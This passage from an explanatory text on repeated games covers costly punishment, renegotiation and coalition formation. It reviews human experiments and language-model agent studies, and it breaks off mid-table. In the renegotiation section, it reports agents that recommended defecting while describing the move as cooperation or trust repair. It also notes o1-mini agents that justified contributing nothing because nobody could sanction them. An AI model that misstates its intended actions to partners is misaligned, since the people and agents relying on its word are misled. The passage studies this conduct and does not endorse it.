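In the last round with fixed groups, 82.5% of players contributed all their tokens when fines were possible. Without fines, 53% contributed nothing. Contributions jumped as soon as fines became available, so many players expected, correctly, that others would use them. In fixed groups, a player who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points and lost about two thirds of the round's income.

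Players in fixed groups might punish to get larger contributions from the same people later. That motive can hardly explain the results when groups changed every round. Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, removed it completely by ensuring that none of their 240 participants met the same person twice. More than four in five still paid to punish someone at least once.

Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free riders. Like guilt about a broken promise, anger changes the payoffs. In a model by Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, some players dislike unfair outcomes. A selfish minority can prevent a fair-minded majority from cooperating if there are no fines, but fines can allow even a fair-minded minority to make everyone cooperate.

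### Punished cooperators and retaliation

Punishment can enforce bad conduct as well as good. If players expect a fine for contributing, they will stop contributing, and the same devices that make them punish defectors can make them punish cooperators. Boyd and Peter Richerson acknowledged this in the title of their 1992 paper, "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups".

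Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) had people in 16 cities play ten rounds of the same version of Game B, in which each token spent on a fine took three from the player fined. Almost everywhere, some players punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. This was rare in places such as Boston and Copenhagen, but in others, including Athens and Muscat, it was common enough to cancel the benefit of having fines. Average contributions with fines ranged from 5.7 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. Punishment of cooperators was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. Revenge is one likely motive, although players could only guess who had fined them.

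In an experiment by Nikos Nikiforakis (2008), players learned who had fined them and could fine those people in return. They retaliated against about a quarter of all fines. Cooperators became less willing to punish, contributions fell, and groups ended up with less than groups that had no fines. Fehr and Gächter had protected punishers from retaliation by showing each player only the total number of punishment points received.

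Retaliation can have a large effect on the punisher in Game B. If she expects a counter-fine of 0.6 a quarter of the time, punishing lowers her payoff by 0.35 on average instead of 0.2, and the δ she needs rises from 0.25 to 0.37. If retaliation is certain, she needs a δ of 0.57, which is more than the group would need under grim trigger. A group can prevent retaliation by hiding who punished, but then it can't see who failed to punish, so it can't hold punishers to their duty. If fines were written into a contract, no one would have to decide whether to punish, which would remove much of the reason to retaliate against a particular person.

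### When punishment costs more than it yields

Each fine in Game B destroys 0.8 in total, while each additional contribution creates 0.6. A fine therefore leaves the group better off only if it leads to more than 4/3 extra contributions, from the offender or from others who see the fine. The group loses least to fines when the threat is so credible that players rarely have to carry it out. A new group may lose a lot while its members are still learning who will punish whom.

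Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) tested this by having groups of three play for either 10 or 50 rounds, with or without fines. In the short games, the cost of punishing outweighed the gain from higher contributions. In the long games, groups with fines earned clearly more than groups without them, because contributions stayed high and fines became rare. Many of the discouraging results on costly punishment come from games of about ten rounds, so they may be a poor guide to groups that stay together.

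Talking first can also reduce the waste. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied groups of eight that shared a common-pool resource, one that users deplete, such as a fishery or a groundwater basin. The table shows the percentage of the highest possible net return that the groups earned in the version with the larger endowments.

| | Before fines and fees | After fines and fees |
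|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fines | 21 | 21 |
| Fines only | 37 | 9 |
| One discussion only | 55 | 55 |
| One discussion, then imposed fines | 85 | 67 |
| One discussion, then fines the group chose | 93 | 90 |

Groups that could only fine their members ended up worse off than groups with no way to govern themselves. Players used fines heavily, sometimes against people who had done nothing to deserve it. When a group had discussed and agreed on a rule first, a fined player knew what to do differently. The last row probably overstates the value of letting groups choose whether to have fines, because those that voted for them may have been more cooperative to begin with.

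### AI agents that punish

The first notable AI agents to punish broken agreements played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and then move at the same time. János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) built agents that could agree on joint plans. Agents that broke these plans did well at the expense of agents that always kept them. The researchers then built agents that responded to a breach by trying to hold back the offender for the rest of the game, even when this hurt their own position. This removed most of the advantage of breaking agreements. The researchers had built punishment into these agents' goals, so none of them could decide to leave punishing to others.

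*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven copies of a language model in a public goods game lasting 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and contributed up to 20 tokens. The members of each group then split 1.6 times their total contributions equally. Only one group allowed sanctions. Its members had 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewards and fines. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and a token spent on a fine took away three. Agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round.

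The design follows a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, in which almost all the human participants eventually moved to the group with sanctions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Average contribution | Share choosing sanctions (%) | Fines per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0.50 | 41.4 |
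| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5 | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100.0 | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9 | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6 | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0 | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| People | 18.3 | 92.9 | 1.66 | – |

Every model gave more rewards than fines, while people did the opposite. Rewards can also motivate contributions, but members have to keep paying them even when everyone cooperates, whereas an effective threat of fines costs nothing because no one has to be fined. In this game, rewards only moved tokens from one agent to another, without reducing the group's total.

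Fines reduced the agents' payoffs. Without them, the average payoff would have been 40 tokens plus 0.6 times the average contribution. (The paper describes the extra 20 tokens as going only to the group with sanctions, but the reported payoffs are possible only if everyone got them.) By that measure, Llama lost about 4.4 tokens per agent per round to fines. GPT-4o contributed 5 fewer tokens than Llama but earned more, because it fined almost nobody. GPT-4o mini lost 7.5 of the 8.9 tokens its contributions created. The high-effort version of o3-mini lost more than 10 tokens and ended up below the 40 that agents would have earned by contributing nothing and fining nobody.

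Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stress that reasoning models cooperated less than the others. The o1-mini agents often justified contributing nothing by pointing out that nobody could sanction them. But all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and o1-preview and the high-effort o3-mini each had a single run. The experiment also cannot show whether the option to punish raised contributions, because agents chose their own group, and a model inclined to cooperate may also be inclined to join a group with sanctions. To find out, researchers would have to assign agents to groups with and without fines, as Fehr and Gächter did with people.

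*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) came closer to such a test, but only for simple programs. Ten agents shared a fish stock that regrew between rounds. Each agent could fine another at its own expense, and the group set a limit on catches. When the researchers switched off punishment after round 15, agents that followed fixed rules exhausted the fish sooner.

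In the versions with language models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, punishment was always available. The agents didn't know the formula linking their actions to their payoffs and had to learn from what happened to them and others. They proposed rules for the group in plain language, voted on them and judged for themselves whom to punish. Gupta and colleagues then removed other parts of the set-up. Groups with neither voting nor information about how others were doing lasted 16 rounds on average before the fish ran out or an agent starved, compared with 21 across all conditions. Groups that voted but couldn't see how others were doing lasted 27 rounds, and 38 if the agents started with selfish instructions. A shared rule therefore seems to have helped these agents, but because punishment was never removed, it remains unknown whether their willingness to fine one another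 also helped.

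## Talking the group out of a punishment

Grim trigger in Game B hurts all four players, so if they can still talk after a defection, they would all gain by agreeing to drop the punishment. Game theorists call this renegotiation.

A threat doesn't deter anyone if everyone expects the group to drop it. In Game A, a player who expects immediate forgiveness gets 1.5 by defecting and 1 in every later round, which is better than steady cooperation at any δ. So cooperation can fail because the players could restore it too easily. Subgame perfection doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that no player would abandon the punishment alone, and here all of them would abandon it together. Debraj Ray's lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006) point out that the threat would work if players could talk once at the start and then cut off communication.

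### Which agreements survive further talk

Two 1989 papers, Bernheim and Ray's *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* and Farrell and Maskin's *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, independently proposed the same minimum test. An equilibrium specifies what the players do after every possible history. It fails the test if what it specifies after one history is better for every player than what it specifies after another, because the players would agree to switch to the better plan. Farrell and Maskin describe an equilibrium that passes as "weakly renegotiation-proof", and Bernheim and Ray call the same property "internal consistency". Grim trigger fails in both of our games because everyone prefers the cooperation it prescribes before a defection to the collapse it prescribes afterwards.

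The test only compares what an equilibrium prescribes after different histories. Permanent defection passes because it prescribes the same thing after every history, so the players have nothing better to switch to within the equilibrium. The two papers differ in how they treat attractive alternatives outside the equilibrium.

Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and no other equilibrium that passes it would ever give every player more. Some games have no such equilibrium. Farrell and Maskin also suspect that the requirement is too strict, because the alternative that the players prefer may not itself be credible.

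Bernheim and Ray let players reject an alternative that is open to the same kind of challenge. Suppose everyone would like to move from plan P to plan Q, but a chain of equally tempting moves leads from Q back to P. The players may then stay with P. A set of equilibria is "consistent" if every challenge to it can be answered like this, and every game has at least one such set. Farrell and Maskin reply that players might not find this reasoning convincing, especially if Q is consistent too.

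In 1987, David Pearce instead allowed punishments that hurt everyone, unless another self-enforcing arrangement would leave everyone better off even at its worst moment. Under his definition, the payoff players lose by being able to renegotiate shrinks to zero as they become more patient.

### Penance in Game A

A punishment can survive renegotiation if those who carry it out gain from it. Suppose player 1 defects in Game A. As punishment, player 1 must cooperate in the next round while player 2 defects, and then both go back to cooperating. If player 1 refuses, the same punishment is due in the following round.

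Player 2 gets 1.5 in the penance round instead of the 1 she would get by forgiving, so she has no reason to forgive early. Player 1 gets −0.5. From the round after that, payoffs are the same as if nobody had defected, so we only need to compare two rounds. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

1 + δ ≥ 1.5 − 0.5δ,

that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

Player 1 must also be willing to do the penance. Refusing forever gives 0 in every round, because player 2 keeps defecting. Accepting is worth −0.5 + δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 0 when δ is at least 1/3. The scheme therefore requires no more patience than grim trigger. It is also strongly renegotiation-proof, because no way of playing Game A would give both players more than the penance and what follows it.

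Farrell and Maskin report that van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) found that mutual cooperation survives renegotiation at every δ at which it can be an equilibrium. They consider this unusual. In a prisoner's dilemma, one player can be held to the lowest payoff the other can force on it while the other does better than under cooperation, and many games offer no such punishment. When two firms sell the same product and compete on price, they can share the full monopoly profit in a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium only if each gets at least 32% of it. Without renegotiation, any positive share would be enough if the firms were patient enough. In a variant of stone-paper-scissors, renegotiation rules out all payoffs except those of the one-shot equilibrium.

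*A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) identifies a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof that certain conditions are enough for weak renegotiation-proofness, and repairs the proof with slightly stricter conditions. The result for Game A doesn't depend on that proof because it follows directly from the calculation above.

### Penance in Game B

Making the punishers gain is harder with four players, because they benefit from one another's contributions. The table shows what each player would get in the round after a defection.

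| Response to a defection | Offender | The other three |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute (forgiveness) | 0.6 | 0.6 each |
| Only the offender contributes | −0.6 | 0.4 each |
| The offender and one other contribute | −0.2 | −0.2 for one, 0.8 for two |

If the offender contributes alone, the other three get less than they would by forgiving, so all four would agree to cancel the penance. If one innocent player contributes as well, the two who withhold get 0.8 instead of 0.6 and will refuse to forgive. Suppose the group does this for one round and then returns to full cooperation. A player is deterred from defecting when

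0.6 + 0.6δ ≥ 1.2 − 0.2δ,

that is, when δ ≥ 0.75. Grim trigger needs only 0.5.

An offender who refuses to contribute still gets 0.4 from the innocent player's unit. Accepting the penance gives an average of −0.2(1 − δ) + 0.6δ per round, which is at least 0.4 when δ is at least 0.75, as before. The same holds for the innocent contributor, as long as refusing makes that player the next offender. A longer penance requires more patience, since it lowers the payoff from accepting but not the payoff from refusing.

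This arrangement is worse for the innocent contributor than for the offender. At δ = 0.75, the offender breaks even, gaining 0.6 from the defection and losing 0.6, after discounting, in the penance round. The innocent contributor loses 0.4 when the offender defects and another 0.6, after discounting, in the penance round. The group could draw lots for this role, but someone who did nothing wrong would still have to fill it.

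Players can also renegotiate their way out of fines that destroy the offender's money. If the punisher and the offender agree to skip a fine, the punisher saves 0.2, the offender saves 0.6, and nobody else loses anything that round. The punisher would have a reason to insist on the fine if she received the money. Fines of this kind would also spare the innocent players, but the group would need a way to make the offender pay.

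Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions are right for games with more than two players, because some of the players might renegotiate among themselves. In Game B, the two players who are supposed to contribute during the penance could agree to withhold instead, and each would get 0 in that round rather than −0.2.

### Whether talk makes cooperation harder

If players always renegotiate when they can, a rule that discourages them from talking could help them cooperate. McCutcheon (1997), in *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?*, applied this idea to the Sherman Act, the American law that forbids competing firms to discuss prices. A law that makes meetings somewhat costly may help firms collude by stopping them from renegotiating.

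Suppose that in Game A, δ is 0.8 and the players agree to punish a defection with one round of mutual defection. The agreement gains each player 5 compared with permanent defection, while cancelling a punishment gains each only 1. If a meeting lowers each player's payoff by 3, they will meet to make the agreement but not to cancel a punishment. If it lowers each payoff by 0.5, they will meet for both, so the threat of punishment won't deter defection. If it lowers each payoff by 6, they will never meet.

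This argument assumes that a second agreement is as easy to reach as the first. But the player asking for forgiveness has just broken an agreement, and the victim has to trust that player to keep the next one. If she forgives and the offender defects again, she gets −0.5, whereas mutual defection would have given her 0.

Several theories build in obstacles to renegotiation. In Geir Asheim's 1989 theory, any player can demand a return to the original rules at any time. A player could therefore pretend to accept an offer of forgiveness, cheat the other player, and then invoke the original rules, which wouldn't punish the cheating. Players who foresee this will reject the offer. Peter DeMarzo also let any player insist on the original agreement, and found that in a class of two-player games patient players could then reach every outcome in the folk theorem. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated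 Games* models the offers directly. In its model, a group can deter proposals to forgive by agreeing to treat whoever makes one worse afterwards and whoever refuses one better.

How much the offender's record should matter depends on what a defection reveals. In the standard model it reveals nothing, because everyone already knows that all the players are rational and what their payoffs are. If some players may be bad types, who never cooperate, a defection makes it more likely that the offender is one of them. Even then, a patient victim may risk cooperating, since she doesn't need to be very sure of the offender for it to be worthwhile. Cooperating as penance is better evidence than an apology that the offender isn't a bad type, because a bad type can also apologise.

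### People who could renegotiate colluded more

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested the theory with 346 students. They played a two-period game in pairs, and each player chose a low, medium or high price in each period. In period 1, if both chose high, each got 60 units of experimental money. If one cheated by choosing medium, the cheat got 114 and the other player lost 24. In period 2, each player got 120 if both chose high, 90 if both chose medium and 30 if both chose low, and all three outcomes were equilibria.

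Cheating in period 1 therefore gained a player 54. A switch from high to medium prices in period 2 took away only 30, while a switch from high to low took away 90, so only the threat of low prices could deter cheating. The punishment hurt the victim as much as the cheat. The theory predicts that if players could talk between the periods, they would always agree on high prices in period 2 and collusion in period 1 would disappear.

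The students played this game 20 times, with a new partner each time. Nobody could communicate in the first ten games, and by the tenth only 4% chose the high price in period 1. Some groups could then send messages. The table shows the percentage of students who chose the high price in period 1 by the end. For students who had kept an agreement, it also shows the percentage who chose the high price in period 2, depending on what their partner had done.

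| Communication allowed | High price in period 1, last game | High in period 2 if partner kept agreement | High in period 2 if partner cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages about period 1 | Close to 0 | 90 | 9 |
| Fixed messages about both periods | 12 | 99 | 33 |
| Open chat before period 1 | 72 | 97 | 45 |
| Open chat before each period | Highest of all, with no decline | 100 | 65 |

Talking between the periods weakened the punishment, as the theory predicts. After one player had cheated, 89% of the conversations included a proposal to choose high prices, and 64% of the pairs that heard such a proposal then chose them. Towards the end, cheating on an agreement raised a player's total payoff by 35 units on average. Even so, the chance to renegotiate increased collusion significantly.

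When people could chat only before period 1, explicit threats to respond to cheating with low prices helped most. Receiving such a threat reduced the estimated probability of cheating by 26 percentage points. Receiving a promise had no significant effect. Players who sent a threat were 40 points less likely to cheat themselves, and those who sent a promise were 19 points less likely, but they may already have decided to cooperate when they wrote the message. Collusion in this group fell at first and recovered as threats became more common.

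People limited to fixed messages also made threats, but 90% of their explicit threats named the medium price, which was too mild to deter anyone. Agents given a menu of messages that includes an adequate threat may therefore still not choose it.

Cooper and Kühn credit verbal reproach for the success of the groups that could renegotiate. In these groups, 73% of the players who were cheated told their partner off, often harshly. In a follow-up experiment, players could exchange fixed messages before period 2 but couldn't reproach anyone, and the chance to renegotiate made little difference. A similar experiment by Ola Andersson and Erik Wengström, also with limited messages, found less cooperation when players could renegotiate.

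The evidence that reproach deters cheating is indirect. Of the 76 people who could renegotiate, 56 never received a reproach, and they broke only 2% of their agreements. But people who rarely cheat will rarely be reproached, whether or not they fear it. The other 20 broke about half of their agreements, and a reproach didn't make them cheat less. Software agents that care only about their payoffs would have no reason to mind a reproach, so the original prediction may fit them better than it fits people.

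### Language-model agents after a defection

We found no experiment comparing language-model agents that can talk after a defection but before the punishment with agents that can't. The closest studies look at how models retaliate and try to make amends.

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 mostly kept defecting once the other player had defected. When the researchers added to the prompt that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began to cooperate again in round 3. An excuse can therefore make a model more lenient, but this one came from the researchers, not from an offender who stood to gain by it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents using newer models answered defection with defection in at least 89.5% of the relevant games, but the paper did not test whether an offender could talk them out of it.

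*From Apology to Action* (2026) let agents apologise and offer compensation after a defection. Some agents recommended defecting in the next round while describing this as cooperation or as a way to repair trust. The messages don't show whether these agents were trying to manipulate their partners, had misread the payoffs or had failed to match their words to their actions. In each case, a partner who took the friendly wording as a promise to cooperate would have expected the wrong move.

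## Coalitions that deviate together or cooperate in part

In an equilibrium, no player gains by defecting alone, but two or three players may still gain by defecting together. A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions jointly. Agents that can talk in private may form one, and somebody who runs several agents has one from the start. Coalitions can also help cooperation. If some players refuse to take part, the others may do better by contributing among themselves than by giving up.

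### What members can promise one another

Suppose a coalition in Game B chooses its contributions together and everyone outside it contributes nothing. A single player gets 0, and so does each member of a pair, because two contributions would return only 0.8 to each of them. Three players can contribute and get 0.2 each, and all four can get 0.6 each. Full cooperation is therefore in the core, the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for all its members by acting on its own.

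This calculation assumes that outsiders respond to a breakaway by withholding their units. They can do so in a repeated game, but in a single round they have already chosen, and a lone defector among three contributors gets 1.2.

Robert Aumann's strong equilibrium (1959) requires that no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their strategies while everyone else's stay fixed. One-shot Game B has no strong equilibrium, because universal defection is its only equilibrium and all four players would gain by contributing together. The requirement is even harder to meet in repeated games, because a deviating coalition can commit to a plan for every later round, including one its members would later want to break.

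Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston (1987) doubted that coalition members could trust one another that far. In their coalition-proof equilibrium, a joint deviation counts only if no smaller group within the coalition would want to make a further deviation that meets the same standard. Universal defection in one-shot Game B is coalition-proof. If all four agreed to contribute, each would still gain by keeping the unit, so the agreement would not hold.

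### Agreements that last one round

In *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, Ali and Liu (2026) assume that members of a coalition can make binding agreements about what to do in the current round, but not about later rounds. Members take as given how the whole group will respond from the next round on. A plan for the repeated game is stable if, after every possible history, no coalition can make all its members better off with such a one-round agreement.

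Grim trigger fails this test in both of our games. After a defection in Game B, everyone expects 0 in every later round. If all four contribute once, each gets 0.6 and loses nothing afterwards, so they will do it, and do it again in the next round. They never have to change their expectations about the future, whereas in the renegotiation theories players have to agree to restore cooperation. Ali and Liu prove that in any symmetric game, a plan in which the players always act alike can sustain only an outcome that no coalition would want to leave even in a single round.

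Much depends on whether members carry out a one-round agreement. Ali and Liu also define a version of their equilibrium in which the agreement must be coalition-proof, and grim trigger satisfies that version in Games A and B. During the punishment, each of the four would agree to contribute and then keep the unit, so the agreement would fail. The threat of a general collapse is therefore least believable among agents that can bind one another for short periods.

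### Scapegoats

Patient players do not need grim trigger. Ali and Liu prove a folk theorem for the case where everyone sees everything, including which players acted together. If no two players have perfectly aligned interests, sufficiently patient players can sustain every outcome that gives each of them more than their floor, as in the ordinary folk theorem.

The proof relies on a coalition needing the consent of all its members. For each possible coalition, the group names one coalition member as the scapegoat. If the coalition deviates, the group punishes the scapegoat as though she had acted alone and pardons the rest. She refuses to join, so the coalition never forms. Peter DeMarzo had used the same device in 1992 for games of fixed length.

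It also solves a problem in Game B, where the two players who are supposed to contribute during the penance could agree to skip it. If the group responds by making the original offender repeat the penance, she would gain 0.2 now and lose 0.8 in the next round, so she refuses the deal if δ is at least 0.25. This condition is already met, because the penance itself requires a δ of 0.75. At that level, no coalition of any size can gain in any round if the group always punishes one member of any coalition that defects, and picks the player already doing penance where there is one.

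Scapegoats are useless against players whose payoffs always rise and fall together, because the group can't punish one without punishing the other equally. Ali and Liu give the example of two players who both get 1 if they choose the right pair of actions and 0 otherwise. No threat can hold them below 1, however patient they are. But if their interests differ even slightly and they are patient, threats can again hold them close to 0.

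Two agents that both maximise one owner's total earnings would count as a single player in this sense. This sometimes makes cooperation easier to sustain. Under grim trigger in Game B, the owner of two agents gains 0.4 by withholding both units and then loses 1.2 in every later round, so a δ of 0.25 is enough to deter her, compared with 0.5 for separate players.

### Payments that others can see

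Ali and Liu find that a coalition whose members can pay one another is no harder to split if everyone sees the payments, even though whoever gains most from a deviation can compensate the scapegoat.

In their example, a firm can buy up to 10 units a round from either of two suppliers. Each unit is worth 1 to the firm and costs nothing to make. In a single round the firm can make the suppliers compete with each other, and the only outcome in the core gives it all 10. Suppose the three want to sustain a split that gives the firm 4 and each supplier 3, and that δ is 2/3.

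The firm could cut out one supplier and share the 10 with the other. The group's response depends on how they share it:

- If the firm takes 4 or more, everyone returns to the one-round outcome for good, and the suppliers get nothing from then on. The supplier who joined the deal got at most 6 once, which is worth an average of 2 per round. She would have had 3 by refusing.
- If the firm takes less than 4, the group ignores the deal and the old split resumes. The firm has lost money in that round and gained nothing later.

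However the two divide the money, one of them is worse off, so they can't agree on a deal. The group can ensure this only because it sees who paid whom.

Now suppose the others can see that the firm and a supplier made a deal, but not its terms. If any such deal leads to the one-round outcome in every later round, the firm can give the supplier all 10 units of surplus now. The supplier then averages 3.33 per round, which is above 3. The firm gets nothing now and 10 in every later round, an average of 6.67. Both gain, and no other response by the group would do better. Ali and Liu prove that a coalition able to pay its members secretly behaves like one player who maximises the coalition's total. In any stable plan, that total must be at least what the coalition could secure if everyone else tried to keep it as low as possible. In the supplier example, only the split that gives the firm everything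 meets this requirement.

The result applies to a labour market in which firms and workers match repeatedly. If past wages are public, patient players can sustain almost any division of the surplus. If only the employer and the employee know a wage, the only sustainable outcomes are those in the core, however patient the players are. Publishing wages could help workers in plentiful supply hold out for higher pay, or help firms hold down the pay of scarce workers.

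### A prize divided by majority

Secret payments do the most damage when coalitions can get a lot without the other players. Suppose three players divide a prize worth 1 in each round, and any two of them can impose a division. The core is empty because any pair whose shares add up to less than 1 could take more by imposing a different division. Each player belongs to two of the three pairs, so giving every pair 1 would require shares totaling 1.5, which is more than the prize.

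When everything is public, patient players can still sustain an equal split. If two of the three players take the whole prize, the group excludes whichever of them took the smaller share from then on, and the other two get 0.5 each per round. The excluded player gets at most 0.5 once and gives up 1/3 in every round, so she refuses to take part if the discount factor δ is at least 1/3.

The excluded player will try to get back in by offering one of the other two nearly the whole prize for a round. Whoever accepts is then excluded in her place. Accepting gives at most 1, and only once, while refusing gives 0.5 every round, so the offer fails if δ is at least 0.5.

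If payments are secret, the offer always succeeds. For example, if δ = 0.8, refusing is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5 to the insider. If she accepts, the two players get the prize of 1 today, and the formerly excluded player gets 0.5 in every later round, which is worth 2 today. Of this total of 3, the excluded player can secretly pay the insider 2.75 and keep 0.25, which leaves each of them 0.25 better off.

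*Conventions and Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2020), an earlier version of the work, shows that in games where outsiders can't affect what a coalition gets, only outcomes in the core are stable if players can pay each other secretly. The core is empty in this example, so no rule gives the three players a stable arrangement at any δ. The argument requires that players can pay any amount at once. Here, the excluded player needs 1.75 of her own money on top of the prize, so she couldn't make the offer without savings.

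Game B is much safer. Three players on their own can secure only 0.6 between them and a pair can secure nothing, while full cooperation gives those groups 1.8 and 1.2. Even if every pair and every group of three can make secret payments, Ali and Liu's theorem implies that sufficiently patient players can sustain full cooperation. (A payment among all four would have nobody to be secret from.)

### Who joins when outsiders also benefit

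The three players who can secure 0.2 each in Game B might settle for that if the fourth won't contribute. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993) and Scott Barrett (1994) studied this kind of partial cooperation in environmental treaties, where a country that stays out still benefits from the cleaner air. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, describe the standard model, which economists first developed for cartels. Each country decides whether to join. The members then do what is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself. An agreement is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

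One of their examples is Game B with any number of players, if we treat each unit contributed as a unit of pollution avoided. Each unit still gives everybody 0.4.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A coalition of two doesn't contribute, because each member would get back only 0.8 of the 1 she put in. Three members do contribute, because each gains 0.2. If one of them left, the other two would stop contributing and her payoff would fall from 0.2 to 0, so she stays. A fourth player would get 0.6 if she joined but gets 1.2 as an outsider, so she doesn't join. The only stable agreement therefore has three members, whether the population is four or 4,000. In general, the stable size is 1 divided by each player's return per unit contributed, rounded up.

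With four players, this agreement achieves three quarters of the gain from full cooperation. With 100 players it achieves only 3%, because full cooperation would give everyone 39. If the return to each player shrinks as the group grows, so that each contribution always yields 1.6 in total, the stable agreement among 100 players has 63 members and achieves 63% of the possible gain. The outsiders get almost all of this gain, 1.008 each, while the members get 0.008 each.

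The early papers concluded that treaties stay small when there is most to gain from them. That holds in this example, because a higher return per unit lowers the stable size. Karp and Sakamoto object that the result depends on the formula. When they let the cost of avoiding pollution rise with the amount avoided, the stable size can be anything from two countries to all of them, depending on how steeply the cost rises. It has no simple relation to the gains from cooperation.

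The standard model also assumes that members contribute once they have joined. If the three contributors in Game B rely only on grim trigger, a member who keeps her unit gets 0.8 instead of 0.2 in that round, then loses 0.2 in every later round. Deterring this requires a δ of at least 0.75, compared with 0.5 when all four contribute. Partial cooperation is harder to enforce than full cooperation because its members have less to lose.

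All four players might instead announce that nobody will contribute unless everybody joins. Each would then get 0.6 by joining and 0 by staying out, so each would join. But if one stays out anyway, the other three gain by going ahead without her, so selfish players wouldn't carry out the threat.

People seem more willing than purely self-interested agents to carry out the all-or-nothing threat, which is to refuse any organisation that doesn't include everyone. In a public goods experiment by Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl (2009), players could set up an organisation that would make its members contribute. Most of the organisations they formed included every player in the group. Players often rejected smaller organisations that would have left their members better off, because outsiders would have benefited without contributing. A player who gives up 0.2 to stop someone else from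 getting 1.2 makes the threat believable, whereas an agent that cares only about its own payoff would accept the 0.2.

### Penalties, later rounds and payments to outsiders

Members can also penalise outsiders. William Nordhaus (2015) proposed a climate club whose members would put a tariff on imports from countries outside it. In Game B, joining a group that already contributes always lowers a player's payoff by 0.6, so a penalty of 0.6 on every outsider brings everyone in, whatever the size of the population. A penalty of 0.5 leaves the stable agreement at three members. Once everyone has joined, the members don't have to penalise anyone. Until then, they face the usual problem of who gives up payoff to penalise outsiders, and three members who get 0.2 each have little to give up.

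If the players meet repeatedly, the threat of a worse agreement later can replace a penalty. Barrett pointed out in 2003 that patient countries will stay in a large treaty if they believe that leaving it would bring back a small one. Karp and Sakamoto doubt that countries would respond to a departure by returning to a small treaty. In their own model, nobody makes threats, and any country can reopen negotiations at the start of a round. The old agreement then dissolves, and chance determines which stable agreement comes next and who belongs to it.

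Large agreements can survive in this model if the players think new talks are likely enough, but not too likely, to produce another large agreement. Suppose there are ten players, with a return of 0.4 and a δ of 0.95. A negotiation ends with probability p in an agreement among all ten, which gives everyone 3. Otherwise only three players join, and they reopen the talks in the next round. A player who stays out of the full agreement gets 3.6 for a round while the other nine contribute.

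If p is above about 77%, staying out is worthwhile, because the other nine will reopen the talks and another full agreement will probably follow soon. If p is below about 18%, the nine don't think new talks are worth the risk, so they keep their agreement, which gives them 2.6 each, and the outsider free-rides permanently. Everyone prefers to stay in only when p is between these values. The players may go through several failed agreements before they reach a full one, which then lasts.

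Members can also pay outsiders to contribute. *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2025) examines how a fixed coalition can influence players who take no part in its negotiations. A coalition that renegotiates every round can't influence outsiders with promises or threats about later rounds, because they know it will then choose whatever is best for its own members. It therefore has to pay them for their contributions before the current round ends. It can still discipline a member who fails to pay by giving that member a smaller share later.

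In their climate example, each unit of effort by any country is worth 1 to every country, and a country's effort costs it the square of that effort. A country acting alone would choose an effort of 0.5. Two of three identical countries form the coalition. If δ is at least 0.75, the two insiders choose 1 each and pay the outsider 1 in total to choose 1.5. The outsider therefore does more than either insider, whereas outsiders in the joining game contribute nothing.

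Miller and Watson also conclude that insiders earn more than outsiders. In the example, their formulas give this result only when δ is below about 0.57. With more patient players, the outsider earns more, and at a δ of 0.75 or higher it gets 2.25 while the insiders get 2 each. The paper is a preliminary draft and leaves open who would choose to join, but these numbers suggest that even a coalition that can pay for contributions may have trouble attracting members.

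### Language-model agents that choose their groups

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 2,400 trials in which agents sorted themselves into groups to answer questions. Most trials used six agents, two each running 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. In each round, every agent said whether it preferred to stay in its group, move to another or work alone, and one agent moved. A trial ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds.

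Guo and colleagues called the final grouping stable if no single agent said it would prefer to be elsewhere. They compared several prompting methods with two simple rules.

| How agents chose their groups | Stable groupings (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 28.3 |
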